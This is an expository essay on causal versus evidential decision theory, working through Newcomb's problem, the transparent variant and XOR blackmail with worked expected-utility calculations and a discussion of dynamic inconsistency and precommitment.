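# Causal and Evidential Decision Theory Against a Predictor Who Makes Threats

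## What do the two theories say, and what is dynamic inconsistency?

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are two accounts of what makes a choice rational. On both, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. The theories differ in which probability they use. EDT uses the probability of the result given that she does the act, while CDT uses the probability that the result would come about if she did it.

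For most decisions this makes no difference, since an act is usually evidence only of the things it causes. It matters when an act is a sign of something the agent cannot influence. Philosophers often build such cases with a predictor, someone who foresees the agent's choice with known accuracy and acts on the forecast. Some predictors fill boxes with money, and others send threatening letters. In the games with letters, critics object that an agent who follows EDT adopts one plan beforehand and abandons it later, even though what she wants has not changed. It is less clear whether CDT faces the same objection, and the answer depends on what counts as abandoning a plan.

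EDT goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and CDT began as a repair of EDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that expected utility should use the probability of a conditional ("if I did this, that would happen") in place of an ordinary conditional probability. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the idea in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon proposed versions without such conditionals. The versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

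### The two formulas

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the rules in a form that shows how little separates them:

$$U_{\mathrm{EDT}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(o[a,s])$$

$$U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(o[a,s])$$

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a possible state of the world, o[a, s] is the outcome of doing *a* in *s*, and *u* measures how good the agent finds that outcome. The two theories differ only in that evidential decision theory uses P(s | a) where causal decision theory uses P(s | do(a)).

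P(s | a) is a conditional probability, the probability of *s* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. Conditioning on an act means excluding every possibility in which the agent does something else and finding how probable *s* is among those that remain. The calculation does not involve causation. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss goes up, although the first toss does not affect the second.

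Defining P(s | do(a)) requires a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use one with three nodes: a hidden state *s*, an act *a* and an outcome *e*. Arrows run from the hidden state to both the act and the outcome, and from the act to the outcome. The probability of all three together is then a product with one factor per node: the probability of the hidden state, times the probability of the act given that state, times the probability of the outcome given the state and the act.

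Intervening on the act, written "do" in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, removes the middle factor. The agent sets the act directly, so whatever used to push her towards it no longer counts. In the causal graph, this deletes the arrow into the act and keeps the arrow out of it. The hidden state is upstream of the deleted arrow, so its probability doesn't change: P(s | do(a)) = P(s). Conditioning on the act keeps both arrows, so the act is evidence about the hidden state that helped produce it.

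The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a numerical example. Suppose a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent values smoking without cancer at 1, neither at 0, smoking with cancer at −9 and cancer without smoking at −10. She thinks cancer is 80 per cent likely if she smokes and 20 per cent likely if she doesn't. EDT conditions on her choice, so smoking has an expected value of −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining −10 × 0.2 = −2, and EDT recommends abstaining. CDT treats her choice as an intervention, which removes the gene's influence on whether she smokes. Cancer then has the same probability *c* either way, so smoking has an expected value of 1 − 10*c* and abstaining −10*c*, and CDT recommends smoking. Defenders of EDT reply that in any realistic version she would already feel the craving, which is evidence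 about the gene, so smoking would give her no further evidence. If this "tickle defence" works, both theories recommend smoking.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard dispute between the theories is about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that one, and has left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through a version in which the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

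| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential agent conditions on each act, so she assigns probability 0.99 to the million being there if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

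She takes one box, because its expected payoff is much higher. The predictor could be far less accurate than this, since at these stakes EDT recommends taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. Everitt and colleagues therefore think that problems like this are fairly common, since employers can guess how honest their employees are, and parents what their children are up to, somewhat better than chance.

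The causal agent treats her choice as an intervention. The predictor has already acted, so the probability that the opaque box is full is fixed at *p*, whatever she does now.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *p* is. On the three-node graph, the hidden state is the contents of the opaque box. If the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, conditioning on taking one box raises the probability that it is full from 0.5 to 0.99, while intervening to take one box leaves it at 0.5.

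The causal agent hardly needs the formula because she can argue from dominance. In each column of the table, the lower row pays $1,000 more, so she does better taking both boxes however the predictor filled them. The textbook chapter adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. Since the agent knows this, she may as well take both without hearing the advice.

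But dominance arguments are not always sound. Suppose a student reasons that he will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. He is wrong because studying affects whether he passes. A dominance argument needs states that are independent of the acts, and the two theories disagree about what kind of independence is required. Weirich (2015) explains this disagreement in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed's book-length defence of EDT. Ahmed holds that the states must be evidentially independent of the acts, while defenders of CDT require only causal independence. The contents of Newcomb's box are causally independent of the choice but not evidentially independent of it. Dominance therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself, because anyone who accepts the argument already assumes that causal independence is enough.

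### Policies, plans and dynamic inconsistency

An agent who makes a single choice can be inconsistent over time only if she could rank her possible actions at some point before making it.

From there she ranks policies, which game theorists also call strategies. A policy is a rule that fixes what she does after each thing she might observe, such as "Take the coast path unless the forecast is bad, in which case go inland." "Plan" is a looser word for the same thing. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, defines a plan as a specification of what the agent does at each point of choice. Such a plan is a list of acts unless she may learn something between those points, in which case it has to branch depending on what she learns and is a policy in the full sense.

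Schwarz tests for dynamic consistency by asking two questions about a plan. Would it be rational to choose the plan at the start, if the agent could choose among whole plans and be sure of following through? Would it be rational, at each later point, to do what the plan prescribes? Dynamic consistency holds when the answers match. The version most common in the literature, as Schwarz formulates it in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, requires only that if an agent may choose a plan at the start, she may still choose the rest of it after carrying out the early parts. A theory is dynamically inconsistent when an agent who follows it ranks one plan best at the start, but the theory later recommends that she depart from that plan even though her basic desires haven't changed.

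An agent who sees such a departure coming may try to prevent it by precommitment, an earlier act that binds her to a later choice. Everitt and colleagues add a precommitment to Newcomb's problem. The agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract under which she loses $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The evidential agent doesn't need the contract because she will take one box anyway. The causal agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction. The penalty makes one box the better choice, and the predictor will foresee this, so signing helps cause the million to be there. She won't sign after the prediction, because signing can then only lose her $300,000.

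A change of desires is one of several things that resemble dynamic inconsistency but are not cases of it. For example, someone may plan to save for retirement but prefer, each payday, to spend the money on a small treat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) attributes this pattern to the way people discount the future, which can lead them to prefer a small reward over a larger, later one once the small reward is close. The conflict between her plan and her choices comes from her changing desires. Any theory that takes those desires as given will reproduce that conflict, so it doesn't count against the theory.

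It is also not inconsistent for an agent to act differently after learning something, if her policy provided for it. The walker who hears a gale warning and goes inland is still following her policy, even though she has changed her route. She would be inconsistent only if she heard the forecast she had planned for and then did something other than what she had planned. This matters a good deal when the new information is a threatening letter, because the agent knew such a letter might come and could have decided beforehand how to answer it.

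An agent can end up poorer without being dynamically inconsistent. Suppose a causal agent first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of her. CDT ranks taking both boxes best from then on, so she takes both. She will probably leave with $1,000 where an evidential agent would have left with a million, but she has not departed from any plan. Now suppose she hears of the game a day before the prediction. If she could settle on a plan then and be sure of keeping to it, CDT would rank taking one box best, because her settling on it would lead the predictor to fill the box. Once the box is full or empty, CDT ranks taking both best. Her desires are the same on both days and she has learned nothing she didn't expect, so she is dynamically inconsistent, and her willingness to pay for the contract is a symptom of this. Whether she is inconsistent therefore depends on when she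 first hears of the game. Defenders of CDT can accept this second case by saying that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box.

### Three ways to handle a plan one won't keep

Ulysses has to sail past the island of the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay for good. He would most like to hear the song unbound and then sail home. His second choice is to have his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. His last choice is to stay on the island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses his case to distinguish three kinds of chooser.

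A naive Ulysses assumes he can follow any plan he makes. He sets off unbound, intending to sail on, and stays on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses works backwards from what he will want once he hears the song. He sees that he would not sail home if unbound, so he has himself tied up. A resolute Ulysses sails unbound and holds his course because that was the plan. The story only illustrates these three responses. It is not an instance of dynamic inconsistency as defined above, because the song changes what Ulysses wants, and even defenders of resolute choice would not expect him to be resolute here.

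Most decision theorists assume sophisticated choice. They find it hard to see what it would mean for someone to choose against her own preferences to honour an earlier plan, because if she cares about keeping to her plans, that concern should already figure in how she values the outcomes. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier disagree. They think being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves the agent best, even when it requires an act that does not. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests their view better than the Ulysses case does, because the agent's desires stay fixed. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking will gain you nothing. McClennen and Gauthier would drink the toxin if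 they had done well to adopt the plan. Many people find that absurd. The experimental study *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* found that most of its subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated.

Sophistication limits the damage from dynamic inconsistency but does not remove the inconsistency. An agent who pays for a contract because she knows she would otherwise depart from her best plan still cannot carry out that plan without help.

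### What the predictor foresees

Ordinary games against chance do not cause this trouble for an agent who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs in the standard way. The value of a policy π is a sum over the things *x* that she might observe:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{x}P_{\pi}(x)\,V(x,\pi(x))$$

The first factor is the probability of observing *x* under the policy, and the second is the expected utility of doing what the policy prescribes after *x*. If how she would respond to *x* doesn't affect whether she sees *x*, as with a weather forecast, the best policy consists of the best response to each observation, and she has no reason to depart from it when an observation arrives. But if someone predicts her responses and uses that prediction to decide what to show her, the first factor also depends on the policy. The better policy can then include a response that is worse once she has observed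 *x*.

The predictor in Newcomb's original problem forecasts an act, namely how many boxes the agent will take. The agent does take some number of boxes, so the forecast always comes out true or false. In a variant due to Gary Drescher, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if she foresees that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. She is forecasting how the agent would respond to an observation. If she expects that the agent would take both boxes, she leaves the second one empty, and the agent never makes that observation.

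Suppose again that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The policy "leave the $1,000 if both are full, otherwise take both" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The policy "take both whatever I see" is worth $11,000. But an agent who sees two full boxes has to choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. CDT favours the larger sum, and so does EDT, because she can see the million and her act is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of either theory would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they had notice before the prediction. So followers of EDT can also do badly when the predictor forecasts what they would do on seeing both boxes full, although they do well in the original Newcomb problem.

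A blackmailer wants to know how a target would respond if threatened, and may never threaten one who would refuse. In XOR blackmail, as Soares and Levinstein describe it, the predictor predicts how the agent would respond to a demand for money before deciding whether to send it. In mechanical blackmail, she starts a harmful process only against someone she expects to pay to stop it. In both games, the predictor bases her decision on how she expects the agent to respond, even when she makes no threat.

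## Why does evidential decision theory pay in XOR blackmail while causal decision theory refuses?

XOR blackmail began as a replacement for the smoking case, which doesn't count against EDT if the tickle defence works. In *Exploiting EDT*, Benya Fallenstein (2014) was uncomfortable relying on the smoking case to argue against EDT, because an artificial agent would know its own goals, so the defence would apply to it. Fallenstein and Nate Soares wanted a case in which EDT still goes wrong when the agent knows exactly what it wants. They called the case they found Evidential Blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014).

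An artificial agent that trades on the stock market has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would force the executive out, in which case it would lose $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has the agent's source code, can predict perfectly what it will do, and finds out whether there is a scandal. She then works out whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and she predicts payment, or if there is a scandal and she predicts refusal. In it she explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million, without revealing whether there is a scandal.

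An agent that follows EDT pays, because if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The researcher writes to such an agent whenever there is no scandal, so she can expect to collect 99.6 per cent of the time.

In a later version by Soares and other co-authors, the agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay on receiving it, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains this rule. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. The demand is a thousandth of the damage, compared with two-thirds in the stock market version, which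 makes a large difference once the predictor can make mistakes.

### The choice with the letter in hand

The agent has opened the letter and must decide whether to pay. Her possible results are as follows.

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

If the predictor is infallible, the letter rules out two of the four cells: the one where the agent pays and has termites, and the one where she refuses and has none. EDT conditions on each act, so it compares the two cells that remain. Paying has an expected value of −$1,000 and refusing has an expected value of −$1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying.

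CDT compares the cells within each column. On the causal graph that Soares and Levinstein draw, an arrow runs from the infestation to the predictor's decision to send the letter, and another from that decision to the agent's act. The infestation lies upstream of the act, so intervening on the act leaves its probability unchanged. If *q* is the probability she gives to termites after reading the letter, her two options are worth:

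$$U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{pay})=-1{,}000-1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

$$U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{refuse})=-1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. A causal agent who knows that she will refuse can infer from the letter that she has termites, so her *q* will be close to 1. She still refuses, because paying would not get rid of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the causal decision theorist should refuse but find her reasons odd. If asked afterwards what would have happened had she paid, she will say that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there and she would be $1,000 poorer. That would mean the predictor had made a mistake, although she is certain that it never does. A causal decision theorist can accept this description, because her theory holds fixed everything the act cannot influence, including the earlier prediction, even when she imagines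 an act that would have falsified it. Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends refusing, because a disposition to pay changes the circumstances in which the letter comes but not whether there are termites.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor for simplicity and say that replacing it with a fallible one is trivial. Making that change shows how little accuracy the predictor needs for the case to work.

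Suppose the agent gave termites a probability of 1 per cent before the letter came, and that the predictor forecasts correctly with probability *r*. Suppose also that the forecast is equally reliable for payers and refusers, with or without termites, and that payers are no more or less likely than refusers to have termites. The predictor sends the letter if she finds no termites and forecasts payment, or finds termites and forecasts refusal. An agent who will pay therefore gets the letter with probability *r* if she has no termites and 1 − *r* if she has them. For an agent who will refuse, these probabilities change places. Writing *T* for termites and *L* for the letter, Bayes' rule gives:

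$$P(T\mid L,\text{pay})=\frac{0.01(1-r)}{0.01(1-r)+0.99\,r}$$

$$P(T\mid L,\text{refuse})=\frac{0.01\,r}{0.01\,r+0.99(1-r)}$$

At r = 0.99, the probability of termites given the letter is 0.0001/0.9802, or about 0.01 per cent, for an agent who pays, and 0.0099/0.0198, or 50 per cent, for one who refuses. A refuser who gets the letter is no longer certain that she has termites, because the predictor may have mistaken her for a payer. EDT therefore values paying at about −$1,102 and refusing at −$500,000.

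| Accuracy | Termites if she pays | Termites if she refuses | EDT value of paying | EDT value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00% | 1.00% | −$11,000 | −$10,000 |
| 51% | 0.96% | 1.04% | −$10,612 | −$10,404 |
| 52% | 0.92% | 1.08% | −$10,238 | −$10,824 |
| 90% | 0.11% | 8.33% | −$2,121 | −$83,333 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50.00% | −$1,102 | −$500,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

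EDT recommends paying once the probability of termites given refusal exceeds the probability given payment by more than 0.001, which is the demand divided by the damage. This happens at an accuracy of about 51.3 per cent, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss can collect from an evidential agent. CDT recommends refusing at every accuracy, because under CDT the expected value of refusing is always $1,000 higher than that of paying.

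With the original sums and a 0.4 per cent prior chance of scandal, the researcher would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time before EDT recommended paying, a much higher accuracy than the termite version requires. At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of a scandal given refusal is 28 per cent. The expected loss is then about $43 million, less than the $100 million demand, so EDT recommends refusing. Someone who doubts that such accurate predictors could exist has some reason to dismiss Evidential Blackmail, but that doubt hardly affects the termite version.

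### Would it help to know oneself better?

It is natural to try the tickle defence here too. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, she learns nothing more about the box from her own choice. The tickle "screens off" the state from the act:

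$$P(\text{state}\mid\text{tickle},\text{act})=P(\text{state}\mid\text{tickle})$$

Real predictors do not supply tickles, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a reflective agent always has a substitute in the knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He reasoned that whatever lets someone predict a rational agent's choice must work through those beliefs and desires. If she already knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence, and EDT agrees with CDT.

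Abram Demski, commenting on Benya Fallenstein's post, tried to translate this into the stock market case. The agent knows that it is the kind of agent that pays, so it assumes that the researcher predicted payment. When it considers refusing, it still assumes this, and its opinion about the scandal stays the same. Refusing would then save it $100 million, so it refuses.

Demski thought the translation implausible, and with an infallible researcher it does fail. If the agent refuses, she must have predicted the refusal and sent the message because there is a scandal. An agent that gives refusal any probability has to accept this inference, however much it knows about its own beliefs and desires. Demski also made the point more technically, using artificial agents designed to do something else if they can ever prove what they are about to do. Such an agent can't predict that it will pay, but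 it still knows that the researcher's forecast will match whatever it does, so it seems that it will pay.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) puts the same perfect correlation into the smoking case by imagining an all-knowing predictor who truthfully tells the agent that either she has the harmful lesion and will smoke, or she lacks it and will not. Abstaining would then be conclusive evidence that she has no lesion, however well she knows her cravings, so the tickle defence, which works in the ordinary smoking case, no longer helps.

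With a fallible predictor, whether the defence succeeds depends on the source of the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor reads people's characters perfectly and errs only because they sometimes act out of character. An agent who knows that she is a payer by character and receives the letter can conclude that she has no termites, whatever she does now, so EDT recommends keeping the $1,000. If this reasoning shows that she is a refuser by character after all, the letter means that she has termites, and paying still makes no difference. EDT therefore recommends refusing in this version, and the defence succeeds. But the mistakes could instead be random errors in forecasting the act itself, as the calculation above assumed. Then nothing the agent knows about her character removes the correlation between her act and termites, so EDT recommends paying.

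Jeffrey proposed a different amendment to EDT, requiring an agent to choose only a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best once she is confident that she will do it. Suppose the agent has received the letter from an infallible predictor and is 99 per cent sure that she will pay. She is then 99 per cent sure that she has no termites, but refusing would still be evidence that she has them, so paying looks better. If she is instead 99 per cent sure that she will refuse, she expects termites, but there are none in the 1 per cent of cases where she pays, so paying again looks better. Paying is therefore the only ratifiable act, and the requirement supports EDT's verdict.

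An agent following EDT can avoid paying only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero. Probabilities conditional on paying are then undefined, so EDT cannot evaluate that option. Yudkowsky and Soares think this doesn't help EDT, because someone would first have to work out that refusing is right, which a theory of rational choice is supposed to do, and then convince the agent that she is certain to refuse.

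### Could the reader be a simulation?

Another reply is that the predictor might make her forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent reading the letter. The simulation would be useless if the simulated reader could tell that she was simulated, so a real reader cannot tell whether she is simulated either. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that this uncertainty makes an agent reason more impartially, as if she did not yet know her position in the game. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes the stronger claim that the uncertainty would lead followers of both theories to act as though they had not updated on what they saw.

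To test the reply on the termite letter, suppose that the predictor always runs one perfect simulation, and that the simulated reader cares about the real agent's money. The simulated reader's choice determines whether a real letter goes out. Because the agent may be either the simulated reader or the real one, she needs a rule for estimating the chance of termites, and the result depends on the rule she uses.

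Under one rule, a possible world keeps its original probability so long as it contains at least one reader in her position. Every world contains the simulated reader, so the chance of termites stays at 1 per cent whether she pays or refuses. EDT now recommends refusing, which has an expected value of −$10,000. Paying has an expected value of −$10,990, because she would also lose $1,000 in the 99 per cent of cases without termites.

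A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to worlds with more readers in her position. If she pays, a world without termites contains two such readers, one simulated and one real, while a world with termites contains only the simulated one. The chance of termites is then 0.01/(0.01 + 1.98), or about 0.5 per cent. If she refuses, the real reader is in the world with termites instead, and the chance is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.99), or about 2 per cent. Paying has an expected value of about −$6,020 and refusing about −$19,802, so EDT still recommends paying.

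*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an evidentialist shouldn't adopt the first rule just because it produces the better-looking result. It holds that the self-indication assumption and a similar rule have independent support as accounts of what to believe, and that working badly with EDT is a separate objection. With the original sums, she would not need to choose between the rules, because under either one paying would cost roughly $100 million to avoid an expected loss of about $1 million.

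The reply also depends on the predictor's method. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes predictors who simulate a person's thinking from those who sort people into categories and look at how earlier participants in each category behaved. If the letter comes from a predictor who only sorts people, the agent has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation. Sorting might well be accurate enough for the predictor's purposes, since EDT recommends paying even when the accuracy is only 52 per cent.

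### The plain defence of paying

An evidentialist can also defend paying without these repairs. Suppose there are 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, 1 per cent of the houses in each group have termites, and the predictor is infallible. The predictor sends letters to the 9,900 payers without termites and the 100 refusers with them. Among those who get letters, every payer loses $1,000 and every refuser loses $1,000,000. An agent holding a letter knows she is in one of these two groups, and she would clearly prefer to be among the payers.

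Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT, but they give the general form of this thought in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. To know how well off she will be if she does an act, an agent should look only at worlds in which she does it, and conditioning on the act restricts her attention to those worlds.

The payers who get letters are better off because the predictor writes only to payers without termites, not because they pay. Payers and refusers each have 100 infested houses, but the payers who own one never get a letter. Soares and Levinstein rely on this point when they call the correlation spurious. But it won't persuade evidentialists, who already accept that paying has no effect on termites and deny that an act needs to have an effect to be worth choosing.

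David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is a poor case for pressing this charge, because FDT also recommends taking one box there, and does so without treating acts as good or bad news. In XOR blackmail, FDT and CDT both recommend refusing, so EDT is the only one of the three that recommends paying. Someone who takes one box simply because it is good news has the same reason to pay the $1,000. But if she takes one box because she thinks the prediction depends on how she decides, she has no similar reason to pay, since the presence of termites does not depend on how she decides.

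Isaacs and Levinstein's case, Torture, has no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. They then show him a light in each of two rounds, erasing his memory in between. The light flashes green 90 per cent of the time if he will go free and red 90 per cent of the time if he will be tortured. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. John sees red, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees it. If he doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90 per cent. If he pays, he may be in the second round looking at a light that he rigged himself, so the chance is somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying only makes the light less informative.

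They regard this as stronger evidence for Lewis's charge than XOR blackmail, because John only has to predict himself and he pays to tamper with a signal. But they concede that the argument fails on one disputed view about how evidence works for people who don't know what time it is, and that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict. XOR blackmail with an infallible predictor avoids both problems, since it needs no memory loss and a ratifiability requirement doesn't change EDT's verdict there.

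### Is it blackmail?

Yudkowsky has objected to the name, saying that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail. In one wording of the letter, the predictor adds that she didn't put the termites there.

An ordinary blackmailer can still choose whether to carry out the threat after making the demand. *The Blackmail Equation* describes a baron who could reveal his affair with a countess. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units, and if she pays him, 10 units pass from her to him. Paying leaves her with −10 if he stays silent and −110 if he talks anyway, so it makes sense for her only if it would lead him to stay silent.

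The predictor who writes about termites does nothing more after the agent responds, so refusing brings no new termites and paying removes none. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* measures harm against a default in which the other party does nothing. By that standard the predictor has not harmed the agent, because the same houses would have termites if she had never written. An agent who gets the letter and refuses to pay even benefits from it, since she learns about her termites for free.

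The name "blackmail" fits the predictor's motive because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, anyone who can predict an evidential agent well enough can reliably get money out of her. But the letter contains no threat, if a threat means saying that you will do harm unless the other person complies. People who advise never giving in to blackmail usually reason that blackmailers will leave alone those who don't pay. The causal agent refuses the termite letter for a different reason, which is that she can see the $1,000 would buy her nothing. Her refusal therefore gives no reason to expect that she would also refuse when paying could stop someone from doing harm.

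## Does evidential decision theory abandon its own plan, and does causal decision theory keep to its own?

An agent who hears about XOR blackmail before any letter comes can compare two policies, paying and refusing. Let *p* be her probability that the house has termites, and suppose that the predictor is infallible. Neither policy affects the termites, so she expects to lose p × $1,000,000 to them either way. A refuser loses nothing else. A payer also gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses $1,000 each time:

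$$V(\text{refuse})=-1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$V(\text{pay})=-1{,}000{,}000\,p-1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

Refusing is better by (1 − *p*) × $1,000. EDT also ranks it higher, because before the letter arrives her policy is no evidence about termites. If *p* is 1 per cent, refusing is worth −$10,000 and paying −$10,990, so an evidential agent would spend up to $990 on a contract that binds her to refuse. She would spend the same amount to have someone stop her mail, since she would not pay if she never saw the letter. Yet if she does read the letter, EDT recommends paying.

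| | Refuse | Pay | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, before any letter | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | Refuse |
| EDT, after reading it | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Pay |
| CDT, before any letter | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | Refuse |
| CDT, after reading it | −$1,000,000 × q | −$1,000,000 × q − $1,000 | Refuse |

As before, *q* is her probability of termites once she has the letter. Her desires don't change, and her policy provided for the letter, so this is dynamic inconsistency in the sense defined earlier.

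CDT recommends refusing at both times. The table assumes that the predictor has not yet made her forecast, so the choice of policy can still affect whether a letter comes. If she has already made it, a policy of paying has an expected cost of $1,000 times the probability that a letter is on its way, so refusing is still better. The causal agent would pay nothing for the contract or to have her mail stopped, because she will refuse anyway.

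The conflict is much larger with the sums that Soares and Fallenstein used in the stock market version. The trading agent expects to lose $600,000 to a possible scandal (0.4 per cent of $150 million). If it will pay on receiving the message, it expects to lose a further $99.6 million to the researcher. An evidential agent would therefore spend up to $99.6 million beforehand to make itself unable to pay.

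The predictor does not have to be infallible either. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, a payer gets the termite letter with probability 0.98, and the contract is worth about $980. At 52 per cent accuracy it is worth about $520, and EDT still recommends paying once the letter arrives.

### How the letter changes the odds

Before the letter arrives, the probability of termites is 1 per cent for payers and refusers alike. Afterwards, it is zero for a payer and 100 per cent for a refuser. The letter creates this correlation because its arrival depends on both the termites and the agent's policy. Selection often has this effect. Suppose a college admits only applicants who are good at mathematics or good at sport, and the two talents are unrelated among applicants. An admitted student who is bad at mathematics must be good at sport.

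Splitting each policy's value by whether the letter comes shows what the evidential agent leaves out once she has read it:

$$V(\text{refuse})=0.01\times(-1{,}000{,}000)+0.99\times 0=-10{,}000$$

$$V(\text{pay})=0.99\times(-1{,}000)+0.01\times(-1{,}000{,}000)=-10{,}990$$

In each line, the left-hand product covers the case in which the letter comes. Once it arrives, the agent compares losing $1,000,000 if she refuses with losing $1,000 if she pays. She no longer takes into account that the first loss had a probability of only 0.01 under a policy of refusing, while the second had a probability of 0.99 under a policy of paying. That difference made refusing the better plan. If no letter comes, by contrast, a payer can conclude that she has termites and a refuser that she has none, so an evidential agent would be glad to learn that she is a refuser.

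The new correlation does not affect the causal agent's choice, because she holds the probability of termites fixed when she compares paying with refusing.

### Regret that the agent can foresee

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, explains in general terms why EDT reverses itself in this way. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. His principle, Weak Desire Reflection, requires an option's desirability now to equal the average of how desirable it may be later, if all she does in between is learn something. To support it, he imagines a friend with the same values and initial beliefs who has since learned more but may only give advice. He argues that anyone should follow that friend's advice, and that a better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

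His example is a small Newcomb problem. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time predicted that Mary would take only A. Otherwise it is empty. EDT values taking A alone at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone acts on it, she sees what is in the boxes, and by then she is not quite certain what she typed. If A is empty, she gets $1 if she typed "both" and nothing if she typed "A". If A is full, she gets $11 if she typed "both" and $10 if she typed "A". So when Mary types "A", she already knows she will soon wish she had typed "both".

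In Schwarz's informal version of the principle, something that is desirable given every answer to a question is also desirable without an answer. He thinks defenders of EDT need to explain what is wrong with closely related principles about preference. XOR blackmail doesn't violate the informal version, because paying is good news only if the letter comes.

*Desire Reflection*, an earlier discussion of Arntzenius's argument, notes that the result it examines would be surprising, since one might then expect EDT to violate the corresponding principle for beliefs too. That principle requires today's probability for a claim to equal the average of the probabilities one may have tomorrow. Arntzenius answers that the principle covers ordinary probabilities but not conditional ones. Mary now gives a probability of 0.9 to A being full if she takes A alone. Once she has looked, this probability will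 be either 1 or 0. If she is undecided and thinks A is equally likely to be full or empty, the average is 0.5 rather than 0.9. EDT uses conditional probabilities to value acts, so the values it assigns can shift in a direction she foresees.

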